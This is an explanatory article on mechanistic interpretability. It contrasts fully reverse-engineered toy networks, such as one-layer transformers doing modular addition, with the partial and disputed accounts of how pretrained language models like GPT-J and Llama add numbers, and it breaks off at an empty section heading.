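# Why language models are harder to reverse-engineer than small models trained on algorithmic tasks

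## What it means to reverse-engineer a neural network

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations on lists of numbers. A second set of numbers, called parameters or weights, determines what each operation does. During training, a program shows the network examples and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the right answers slightly more likely. Nobody writes the resulting procedure, and mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover it from the finished network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to a programmer turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The field has borrowed the programmer's term for it, reverse engineering.

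Researchers have almost completely reverse-engineered a few very small networks that solve one exact problem, such as adding two numbers modulo 113 (keeping only the remainder after division by 113). No one has done this for a language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains, researchers can in principle read every parameter of a language model and record every activation (the output of each internal component) on any prompt. But they still cannot use those numbers to predict how the model will respond to the next prompt.

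### One token's path through a transformer

Most of the relevant networks are transformers, the design that modern language models share. Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", a competent model continues with "Rome". The model first cuts the text into tokens, which can be whole words or fragments. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that one version of Meta's Llama splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model then looks up a vector for each token in a learned table called the embedding. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

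This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is a running total: every layer reads from it and adds to it. A layer has two parts, an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and both add their output to whatever is already there. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the state after layer *n* as a plain sum:

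hₙ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + … + (Attnₙ + MLPₙ)

where h₀ is the embedding. Because the final state is a sum, a researcher can ask what each term contributed to it, and much of the field's method rests on that.

A transformer with no layers would pass the embedding of the last token, "of", straight to the output. Elhage and colleagues show that the best such a model could do is learn which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". To predict "Rome" after "of", the model needs information about the Colosseum from earlier in the sentence, and attention moves that information to the last position. An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. Each head uses the residual stream to compute a query vector for the current position, and a key vector for the current position and each earlier one. How well the query matches each key determines that position's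 weight. The head also computes a value vector for each position, averages these vectors using the weights, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the stream at "of". A head computes where to read from and what to copy separately, with different weight matrices.

The MLP processes each position separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream's entries and passes it through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron multiplies its fixed output vector by this activation and adds the product to the stream. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a language model's parameters. Barez and colleagues associate them with retrieving facts, so the step from "Colosseum" to "Rome" may well happen in one of them.

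The last step is the unembedding, a matrix that turns the final state into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and if the model is correct, "Rome" has the highest. To write a second word, the model appends the first to the prompt and runs again from the start.

### Features, ablation, patching and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents and uses, such as the passage being in German. Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in the activations, and the further the activation vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the property is present. They have not agreed on a definition. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, settle for a property of the input that most people would recognise, while Barez and colleagues also require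 that changing the feature's strength change the model's behaviour. A feature need not have its own neuron, and many features can't have one when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

Ablation is a blunt way to test whether a component matters. The researcher removes the component's contribution, usually by fixing its activation at zero or at its average over a body of text, and checks what the model does worse. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning to the network. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023), researchers fixed one neuron at its average, and the model's loss on German text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by more than 10%.

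Activation patching is more selective than ablation. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but overwrites one activation, such as the output of one MLP layer, with the saved one. If the logit for "Paris" rises relative to the logit for "Rome", that layer carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The researcher repeats this for every layer. The two prompts share everything else, including their language and the fact that they concern a location, so those features cannot cause the change. Ablating a component, by contrast, does damage if the component matters to any of them. But patching can miss components that matter to both prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden will find the components that distinguish the two and miss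 any that handle political leaders in general.

An example from Lincroft and colleagues shows why reading an activation differs from testing it. They use the logit lens, which applies the unembedding before the final layer, to read the layer 20 residual stream at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. The top token is "France", and "Paris" is third. When they copy that state into a prompt about the Colosseum, the model's answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

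A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a given behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the idea with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the mixture of the two and raises the logit of "Prize", and no other component matters. Even in this simple circuit, an experiment can mislead. Copying activations from a run on random words into the "Nobel Peace" run destroys the answer whether it is done at the head, the neuron or either word's embedding, which shows that all of them are necessary. Copying in the opposite direction restores the answer only at the neuron, because the head supplies only "Nobel" and the neuron responds to the two words together. A researcher who ran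 only the second test would miss most of the circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda add that real circuits are typically much messier.

### What counts as an explanation

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it. The paper divides the work into breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing those hypotheses. Testing is needed because a hypothesis can be plausible but wrong. If an attention head copies "Nobel" forward, then removing the head, or feeding it another word, should change the output in a way the researcher can predict.

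This standard is higher than the one for probing. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property of the input, such as the tense of a verb. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, but the model may not use it. In the German example, besides the neuron whose removal did the damage, the researchers ablated 229 others that had been good detectors of the context at some point in training, and most of them made little difference. Probes can also detect the wrong property. Gurnee and colleagues describe a probe for politicians that is trained only on people's names and so cannot tell a representation of "politician" from one of "anything political".

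Sharkey and colleagues distinguish explaining why a model made one particular decision from explaining how it solves a general class of problems, and they reserve the word "mechanistic" for the second. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran for philosophy students, one student gave a model the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and saw "steward" rank high partway through the network before the final layer produced "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions" about the model's general tendencies. Barez and colleagues use "mechanistic" more broadly, to cover both the search for a circuit behind a whole capability and the tracing of features through a single query.

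Some researchers want much more than a tested description. *AlgZoo*, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, defines explaining a model as estimating how well it performs by deduction from its structure, without running it on samples. For a model that must choose among ten numbers, "10% accuracy" is such an estimate, though a very poor one. ARC then measures, in bits, the surprise in every fact the explanation must rely on, and adds whatever surprise remains about the model's true accuracy. It considers the model fully understood only when that total is as small as the amount of optimisation that went into selecting the model. A correct description that is just a long list of special cases does not meet this standard. The number of small networks that count as solved therefore depends partly on the standard used.

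### Four kinds of small model

Researchers use "small model" and "toy model" for at least four different things, and evidence from one does not automatically bear on the others.

A toy algorithmic model is a very small network trained only on one exactly defined task. The usual example, from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), is a transformer trained to take an input of the form "a b =", where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 112, and output their sum modulo 113. It has one layer, four attention heads, 512 neurons and a residual stream of 128 dimensions. ARC's models are smaller still, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, and some are recurrent networks, an older design that reads its input one item at a time. One of their tasks is to find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

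A toy language model has one to four layers. It is trained on ordinary text or code and performs the same task as a large model, but much less well. Elhage and colleagues studied toy models with at most two layers and left out the MLPs because they had had much less success understanding them. GPT-3 has 96 layers and includes both attention and MLPs.

Researchers also study small pretrained language models, and have analyzed OpenAI's GPT-2 small most often. Another common choice is the Pythia family from the research group EleutherAI. Gurnee and colleagues studied seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These are ordinary language models, small only compared with current ones, so a circuit found in GPT-2 small is evidence about a network that learned from real text.

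The fourth kind is an abstract model that researchers build to show a single phenomenon, and it may not process tokens. The best-known example compresses a long list of artificial properties into a layer with fewer dimensions than properties and is trained to reconstruct the list, which shows superposition in isolation. Because researchers invent the inputs, such a model can show that a phenomenon is possible and roughly when to expect it, but showing that it happens in a language model requires separate evidence.

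### What makes an algorithmic task easy

A toy algorithmic model has one task. In the modular addition network, every weight that has any function is used for modular addition, so an ablation that hurts performance can only have hurt modular addition. A language model uses the same weights for French grammar, Python indentation and the location of the Colosseum. A head that matters for one behaviour may matter for hundreds of others, so a researcher who describes its role on one type of prompt can't be sure that the description holds for other types.

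Researchers also know the right answer in advance. Anyone can compute the sum of two numbers modulo 113, and a researcher can write down candidate methods and look for traces of them in the weights. Knowing the task doesn't reveal which method the network uses, since there is more than one way to add. To know the method too, researchers sometimes compile a program directly into a network's weights and use the result to test their tools. With a language model, nobody can write down even the task. Its training data show which token came next in many texts, but no formula gives the token that *should* come next in a new one. Researchers get around this by choosing prompts with a single predictable continuation, such as "Rome", so that they know the right answer for those prompts. Such prompts are harder to choose than they seem. For example, another of the philosophy students wrote a prompt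 to test for rhyme, and the model gave a higher probability to a more common word that did not rhyme.

The modular addition network is easier to reverse-engineer partly because it is small. Its dimensions imply somewhat more than 200,000 parameters, while a large language model has billions or even trillions. Depth probably matters more than parameter count. The modular addition network has one layer, so a neuron's output goes only to the logits, and its effect on them is visible in the weights. In GPT-3, 95 further layers can transform, amplify or cancel the output of a first-layer neuron. Nanda and colleagues simplified their network further by leaving out layer normalisation, the rescaling step that complicates the sum given earlier.

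Finally, a researcher can check every possible input, because there are only 12,769 (113 × 113) pairs of numbers. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of them and tested on all the others, so a computer can verify a claim about how the network behaves on all inputs. Not every toy algorithmic model has this advantage, since ARC's second-largest-number models take real numbers as input, which can't be listed. Language models have far too many possible inputs to check. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens, and real prompts run to thousands. Researchers instead rely on a sample of prompts that they chose or generated, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patching result supports no claim about the model's behaviour outside the distribution those prompts came from.

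## Modular addition: a small model explained almost completely

Nanda and colleagues chose modular addition because small transformers "grok" it, meaning that they memorise the training examples early and then, thousands of steps later, abruptly start to get unseen ones right. To explain the delay, the researchers had to find out what the finished network computes. Their answer is still the standard example of a reverse-engineered network, though other groups have since filled gaps in it and disputed parts of it.

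### Adding numbers as angles

Adding hours on a clock is addition modulo 12. A three-hour meeting that starts at ten ends at one, because the clock face turns numbers into angles and a full turn brings the hand back to where it began. The network adds in the same way, using circles that hold 113 numbers. Each circle has a frequency w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, and the number a sits at the angle wa, at the point (cos wa, sin wa). Consecutive numbers are neighbours if k is 1, but if k is 14 they are 14/113 of a turn apart, so the numbers occupy the same 113 points in a different order.

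Given a and b, the network goes through three steps at each frequency. The embedding supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, following two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The output weights then score every candidate answer c using a third identity:

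cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a+b−c))

The logit of c is the sum of these scores over all the frequencies the network uses. The second step is the hard one, because it multiplies quantities that depend on a by quantities that depend on b. A fixed matrix can perform the third step because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants.

For example, 50 + 80 is 130, or 17 modulo 113. The main network in the paper uses five "key frequencies", with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, c = 17 scores 1 at each frequency, for a total of 5. For c = 18, the five scores are about 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which add up to −1.97.

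One frequency would not be enough to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones. On the k = 14 circle, 25 is right next to the correct answer, 17, and scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14 come to 112, just short of the 113 in a full turn. The other circles order the numbers differently, and over all five the total for 25 is only about 1.4, compared with 5 for 17. The closest wrong answers are 1 and 33, at about 2.6. Since the score depends only on a+b−c, the gap between the right answer and the closest wrong ones is the same for every pair of inputs.

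### The evidence and what it leaves over

Nanda and colleagues offer four lines of evidence. The first is that periodic patterns appear throughout the network. The researchers applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the embedding matrix. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had noticeable strength, and later parts of the network make significant use of only five. The attention weights and neuron activations are also periodic in a and b.

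The second line of evidence comes from the matrix of weights that connects the 512 neurons to the 113 logits. Its rank could be as high as 113, which would mean that 113 independent directions in the neuron activations affected the logits. Its rank is about 10, with one cosine direction and one sine direction for each key frequency. The remainder is less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. Along each of the ten directions, cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explains 93% to 98% of the variance in the neuron activations. The final formula, a weighted sum of five cosines, explains 95% of the variance in all 1.4 million logits (113 candidate answers for each of the 12,769 inputs).

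The third line of evidence comes from individual neurons. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple polynomial in sines and cosines of a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. Each of these neurons also affects the logits only through sines and cosines of that same frequency.

The fourth line of evidence comes from ablation. When the researchers removed the ten directions from the neuron activations, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing uniformly among 113 answers. Deleting any single key frequency from the logits clearly hurt performance, while deleting any other frequency had no such effect. When they deleted everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%.

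That improvement is good evidence that the network uses the key frequencies to compute its answers. It also shows that the formula doesn't describe the network exactly, since the formula performs addition better. The formula leaves 5% of the logit variance unexplained, and 79 neurons miss the 85% threshold. Nanda and colleagues also left out the direct path around the MLP, which has no effect on accuracy but does change the loss. These gaps matter little for understanding how the network gets its answers right, but predicting its exact outputs would require accounting for them.

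The second step has a larger gap, because a ReLU neuron can't multiply one input by another. Nanda and colleagues showed that the MLP outputs the right products, but not how its neurons produce them. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes the MLP as the last black box in the modular addition models, but its own explanation of the MLP is for networks that add in a somewhat different way.

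### Clock or Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, gave the algorithm above the name Clock and reported a second one. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention. In others the researchers fixed the attention so that it weighted all tokens equally, which means that it can only average the two embeddings. The average of two points on a circle is the midpoint of the line between them:

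½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which thin slice of the disc the midpoint falls in. Hence the name Pizza. The midpoint lies at half the angle the network needs, or directly opposite if the first factor is negative. The MLP doubles the angle, and this also removes the difference between a direction and its opposite. The logit of c becomes

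|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The Clock's formula lacks the first factor, which is close to zero when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so a Pizza on that circle can't distinguish them, even though their sums are 8 and 10.

The networks with fixed attention made this kind of error. When Zhong and colleagues reduced one such network's embeddings to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. Its accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. A network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three circles. The networks switched sharply between the two algorithms as the researchers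 varied network width and attention strength. Some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and others did something more complicated that doesn't use circles.

Yip and colleagues worked out how the MLP doubles the angle in Pizza networks. Each neuron has a phase φ, an offset that decides where on the circle it responds most strongly, and the phase of its output weights is almost exactly twice the phase of its input. Its contribution to the logit of c is roughly ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ). If there were infinitely many neurons with evenly spread phases, their sum would be an integral with a known value:

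∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)), for φ from −π to π

Each of the real network's finitely many neurons acts as one rectangle in an approximation of the area under the curve, and none of them multiplies anything. Yip and colleagues found the same pattern in another 150 transformers. They also used this explanation to bound the MLP's error without running the network on every input, which they could not have done if the MLP had remained a black box. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same doubled phases in a network without attention. Each neuron in that network gives a noisy signal, and the noise cancels because the phases are evenly spread, which they compare to majority voting.

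By 2024, researchers had found two algorithms for the same task, and which one a network learned seemed to depend on details of its architecture. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They base it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets you recover a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists. Mathematicians call such lists cosets.

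Although 113 is prime, and so can't be split into smaller factors, a single frequency still narrows down the answer. For 50 + 80, the k = 14 circle gives high scores to 17 and to numbers that differ from it by small multiples of 8, such as 1, 9, 25 and 33. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Each frequency picks out a different set, and the right answer is where the sets overlap. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed to score the right answer comfortably above the others grows only logarithmically with the modulus, and the transformers they trained followed this pattern.

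This description covers both Clock and Pizza by leaving out how the weights do the computation, which is what the two accounts disagreed about. A network with one hidden layer and no learned embedding uses every available frequency. Adding a learned embedding or a second layer cuts this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues list this among the things they can't explain.

In December 2025, several of the same researchers made the stronger claim that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*). They plotted the inputs to all the neurons of one frequency together, for every pair (a, b). The plot should be a circle if the network has already added the angles before the MLP, as the Clock account requires, and a filled disc of midpoints if it is a Pizza network. They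 found a disc in both kinds of network, including a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation. Across 703 trained networks, the two kinds were statistically distinguishable but very close. Only a network that receives the two embeddings side by side, with no adding or averaging, gave a different shape, a torus (the surface of a doughnut). The disc is a flattened projection of that torus.

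Zhong and colleagues mostly compared logits and how they respond to small changes in the embeddings, and on those measures their two networks differ a lot. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the inputs to the neurons. Both sets of measurements can be right, but the teams disagree about what attention has done by the time its output reaches the neurons. Yip and colleagues had already found that the two algorithms aren't sharply distinct. Their Pizza networks add weaker circles at twice each key frequency, which handle the input pairs where a Pizza fails and make the logits look more like a Clock's. All three teams agree that the networks put numbers on circles and add up the scores from several of them. The dispute is about the middle of a one-layer network, three years after Nanda and colleagues described it as fully reverse-engineered.

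### Networks that compose permutations

Addition modulo 113 is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two into a third. Another is the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, combined by doing one rearrangement after another. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks on this group and others and proposed one algorithm for all of them. The network turns each element into a matrix, multiplies the matrices for a and b, and scores each c by multiplying the result by the inverse of c's matrix and summing the diagonal. That sum is largest when c is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the sum is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the Clock is a special case of this algorithm.

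Their evidence resembles that for modular addition. Two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and removing the remaining variance did not change the loss. But the sets of matrices a network learned depended on its random starting weights, so a full description of one network did not apply to another.

Stander, Yu and colleagues rebuilt the same setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and reached a different conclusion. In their account, neurons use cosets, such as the set of all rearrangements that put object 5 in first place. A neuron adds one number that depends on the first rearrangement to another that depends on the second, and the two cancel if and only if the combined rearrangement belongs to the coset. An active neuron therefore rules out every rearrangement in its coset, and enough active neurons leave only one candidate. Stander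 and colleagues tested this with causal experiments and considered the network completely reverse-engineered. They also wrote that even in such a simple setting it is "incredibly difficult" to be confident of one's conclusions.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons combine. They proposed a more detailed account that includes both teams' observations. A correct explanation should let a computer prove that a network is accurate with less work than trying every input, so they tested the explanations by using them to construct such proofs. Trying every input took 2.2 seconds per network, while a proof based on the new account took 0.75 seconds. These proofs guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks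 and guaranteed nothing for about half. Many of the networks with no guarantee turned out to depart from the proposed mechanism, and Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained. Proofs based on the coset explanation alone guaranteed nothing for any of the 100.

As Wu and colleagues say, a failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation, because turning an informal account into a proof involves choices of its own. More worryingly, they repeated Stander and colleagues' causal experiments on a network that the coset explanation could not fit, and the results pointed in the same direction. The experiments could have shown that an explanation was badly wrong, but not whether it was complete.

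### Multiplication and the choice of basis

For a while, small networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to have learned something much messier than those trained to add. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024) applied the same Fourier analysis to multiplication networks. They seemed to use all frequencies about equally, whereas addition networks rely on a few. The paper did not attempt a full account of the algorithm.

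In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) traced the difference to the analysis. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so each can be relabelled by its exponent, or discrete logarithm. Multiplying the numbers then means adding their exponents. For example, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, and their product is 3⁵, which is 243, or 17 modulo 113. A network that has learned this should have activations that are periodic in the exponent. The exponents jump around irregularly as the numbers increase, so these activations look like noise when the numbers are in their usual order.

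Nguyen trained a transformer with the same architecture and settings that Nanda and colleagues used, changing only the task. He then ran the Fourier transform twice, once with the numbers in their usual order and once in order of exponent.

| Measure | Usual order | Order of exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the embedding's spectrum (0 is even, 1 is fully concentrated) | 0.071 | 0.579 |
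| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

Both columns describe the same weights in different bases, where a basis is the set of patterns the analyst uses to describe them. In the second basis, the network appears to do modular addition on exponents, with the same cosine scores as before. Nguyen found the mechanism in about 80% of random seeds and, in follow-up experiments, for ten different primes. His evidence is weaker than Nanda and colleagues' in one respect, because it consists of patterns in the weights and activations, without ablations to show that the network relies on the four frequencies to compute its answers.

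Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) had already used relabelling in *Emergence in non-neural models*. They took networks that multiply modulo 61 and reordered their features by discrete logarithm, which turned a matrix with no obvious pattern into regular stripes. The same thing happened with kernel machines, which are not neural networks, so the pattern seems to come more from the task than from the transformer.

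An analyst who tries many bases can also find order that training did not produce. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, measured how organised multiplication networks looked during training, with the numbers in order of exponent, in their usual order and in random orders. Even untrained networks scored higher in order of exponent, so a fixed threshold would have favoured that ordering before the network had learned anything. Sivasankar therefore required the score for each ordering to rise by the same amount above its untrained level. Order of exponent still reached that mark first in at least 16 of 20 networks for every prime, which showed that its advantage was not just due to its higher starting score.

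A dense, disorderly spectrum is therefore poor evidence that a network's mechanism is disorderly. For multiplication, researchers could use the algebra of the task to work out which relabelling to try. They have no such guide for ordinary text, so when a language model's activations look disorderly, it is much harder to tell whether the mechanism is complicated or the basis is wrong.

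## Addition in pretrained language models

Language models learn to add from ordinary text, only some of which contains sums. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama3.1-8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. The task is close to the one-layer network's, except that the sums are not taken modulo 113. All three models represent each number involved as a single token, so they again predict the whole answer in one step, at the "=" sign.

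Researchers disagree about how pretrained language models add numbers. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier work into studies that find an algorithm inside the models and studies that find a collection of pattern-matching rules.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark are in the first camp. They ran GPT-J on every whole number from 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform to the residual stream after the first layer. Part of the representation repeats every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, which suits a base-10 system: period 10 tracks the last digit and period 2 tracks whether the number is even. Another part rises roughly in a straight line from 0 to 99. A circle combined with a steady rise makes a helix, like a spiral staircase. They added a fourth period, 100, partly because it was strong in the data and partly because they expected a base-10 system to have it. The full description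 is

helix(a) = C · [a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10, 100]

where C is a fitted matrix that places these nine quantities in the residual stream.

Adding 36 and 59 then means adding angles on four circles. On the period-10 circle, 36 is six tenths of a turn and 59 is nine tenths. They add up to one and a half turns, which ends at the position for numbers ending in 5. On the period-100 circle, the angles add up to 95 hundredths of a turn. 95 and 195 have the same position on all four circles and differ only in the straight-line part.

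To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a prompt and then patched in the state for the original number. At the best layer, the real state raised the logit of the original answer by 8.34. A state rebuilt from the nine-term helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. For comparison, they rebuilt the state from nine directions found by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most, without assuming they form any particular shape. That state raised the logit by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect.

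The helix also beat PCA at subtracting 23 and at finding the remainder after division by 2. It did worse on three other tasks: whole-number division by 5 (4.55 against 5.24), multiplication by 1.5 (5.16 against 6.65) and solving x − a = 0 for x (4.56 against 4.77). Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model may represent numbers with additional structure that the helix doesn't capture. The one-layer network used its number embeddings only for addition, whereas GPT-J has to use its number tokens for division, dates and prices as well.

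They call the procedure a form of the Clock algorithm, in which a network adds numbers by adding angles. It runs through GPT-J's 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, as follows:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own positions.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a+b, with help from a few heads.
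4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 and a few late heads convert that helix into logits.

GPT-J has 448 attention heads, and patching 20 of them had 83.9% of the effect of patching them all. Of the 20, 11 carry the helices for a and b, five write the helix for the sum to the output, and four do some of both. The MLPs matter more, and 11 of the 28 account for 95% of their joint effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark then kept only 4,587 neurons, 1% of the total, and fixed the rest at their averages. The model still completed 80% of the prompts. The input to each of these neurons looks like a sum of waves in a, b and a+b, and replacing the real inputs with fitted waves preserved about 75% of this already reduced performance.

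The largest gap is in the third step. Kantamneni and Tegmark found helices for a and b in the input and a helix for a+b in the output, but could not isolate the computation in between. They suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities from the Clock account. Their evidence doesn't settle this, since a Pizza network also produces the angle of the sum, using a different method. The helix for a+b also had less causal effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, which Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest is because Llama has a different type of MLP. They also acknowledge that a model may combine the Clock with other methods.

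### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied mainly Llama3-8B, but also GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They began with the neurons rather than the representation of numbers, and concluded that the model does arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of a single algorithm. The bag is a large, unordered collection of simple rules, each of which makes some answers slightly more likely.

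The running example is 226 − 68. The first MLP adds information about each token. One of its neurons responds to numbers above 100, which include 226, and another to numbers that end in 8, which include 68. Three attention heads then copy information to the "=" sign from the first number, the minus sign and the second number respectively. From layer 16 onwards, MLP neurons at the "=" sign respond to patterns in this information. Neuron 12439 in layer 24, for example, is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and its output weights raise the logits of numbers in that range. This gives a small boost to the correct answer, 158, but also to 157 and 159. A neuron that favoured answers ending in 8 would boost 158, 168 and 178 within that range. The model can therefore answer correctly without any single neuron that identifies 158, as long as the neurons' combined effect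 makes the logit for 158 the largest.

Other neurons respond to only one of the two numbers, for instance whenever the first is even. Their output weights often don't favour any particular answer. Nikankin and colleagues think these neurons supply information to later layers.

Nikankin and colleagues looked for the components involved by patching each attention head and MLP in turn, using problems with operands from 0 to 300 and all four basic operations. The resulting circuit has a faithfulness of 0.96, which means it keeps 96% of the model's performance when they fix the output of every other component at its average. As a proxy for accuracy, they measured how close the correct answer's logit comes to the highest logit. Addition, subtraction and division need six attention heads each, while multiplication needs 20 and still reaches a faithfulness of only 0.90.

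The 0.96 is for a circuit that includes whole MLP layers. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness within the 16 or so layers that produce the answer. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to that operation.

Nikankin and colleagues then sorted these 3,200 neurons into types. A neuron could respond to a range of values, to a remainder, to a digit pattern such as "1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place", or to two equal operands. Division had an additional type, which promotes a few unrelated answers. To test a neuron against a rule that covers, say, 500 prompts, they took the 500 prompts on which the neuron contributed most and checked how many of them the rule covered. An overlap above 60% counted as a match, and 91% of the neurons matched at least one rule. This standard is lenient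 because up to 40% of a neuron's strongest prompts can fall outside its rule, and each neuron had many candidate rules to match. They also chose the types by looking at the neurons' activation patterns, and they acknowledge that this imposes human categories on the model.

The ablations are better evidence. When Nikankin and colleagues removed every neuron of one type, accuracy on the prompts that its rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other prompts fell less. They say the loss was only partial because some neurons do not respond to every prompt that their rule covers, and because several kinds of rule support each answer. They could also identify the neurons that matter for a given prompt just by working out which rules apply to it.

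The account explains the model's mistakes less well. Prompts the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, contrary to Nikankin and colleagues' first guess that the model fails when too few rules cover a prompt. The neurons' total contribution to the correct answer was slightly lower on the prompts it got wrong, which fits the account but doesn't make particular errors predictable.

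The developers of Pythia-6.9B published snapshots from throughout its training, and these show that the model accumulated the rules gradually. At step 23,000 of 143,000, the earliest snapshot with good performance, the rules already explained most of the model's arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method. The one-layer network, by contrast, first memorised its training examples and later switched to a general method.

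### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

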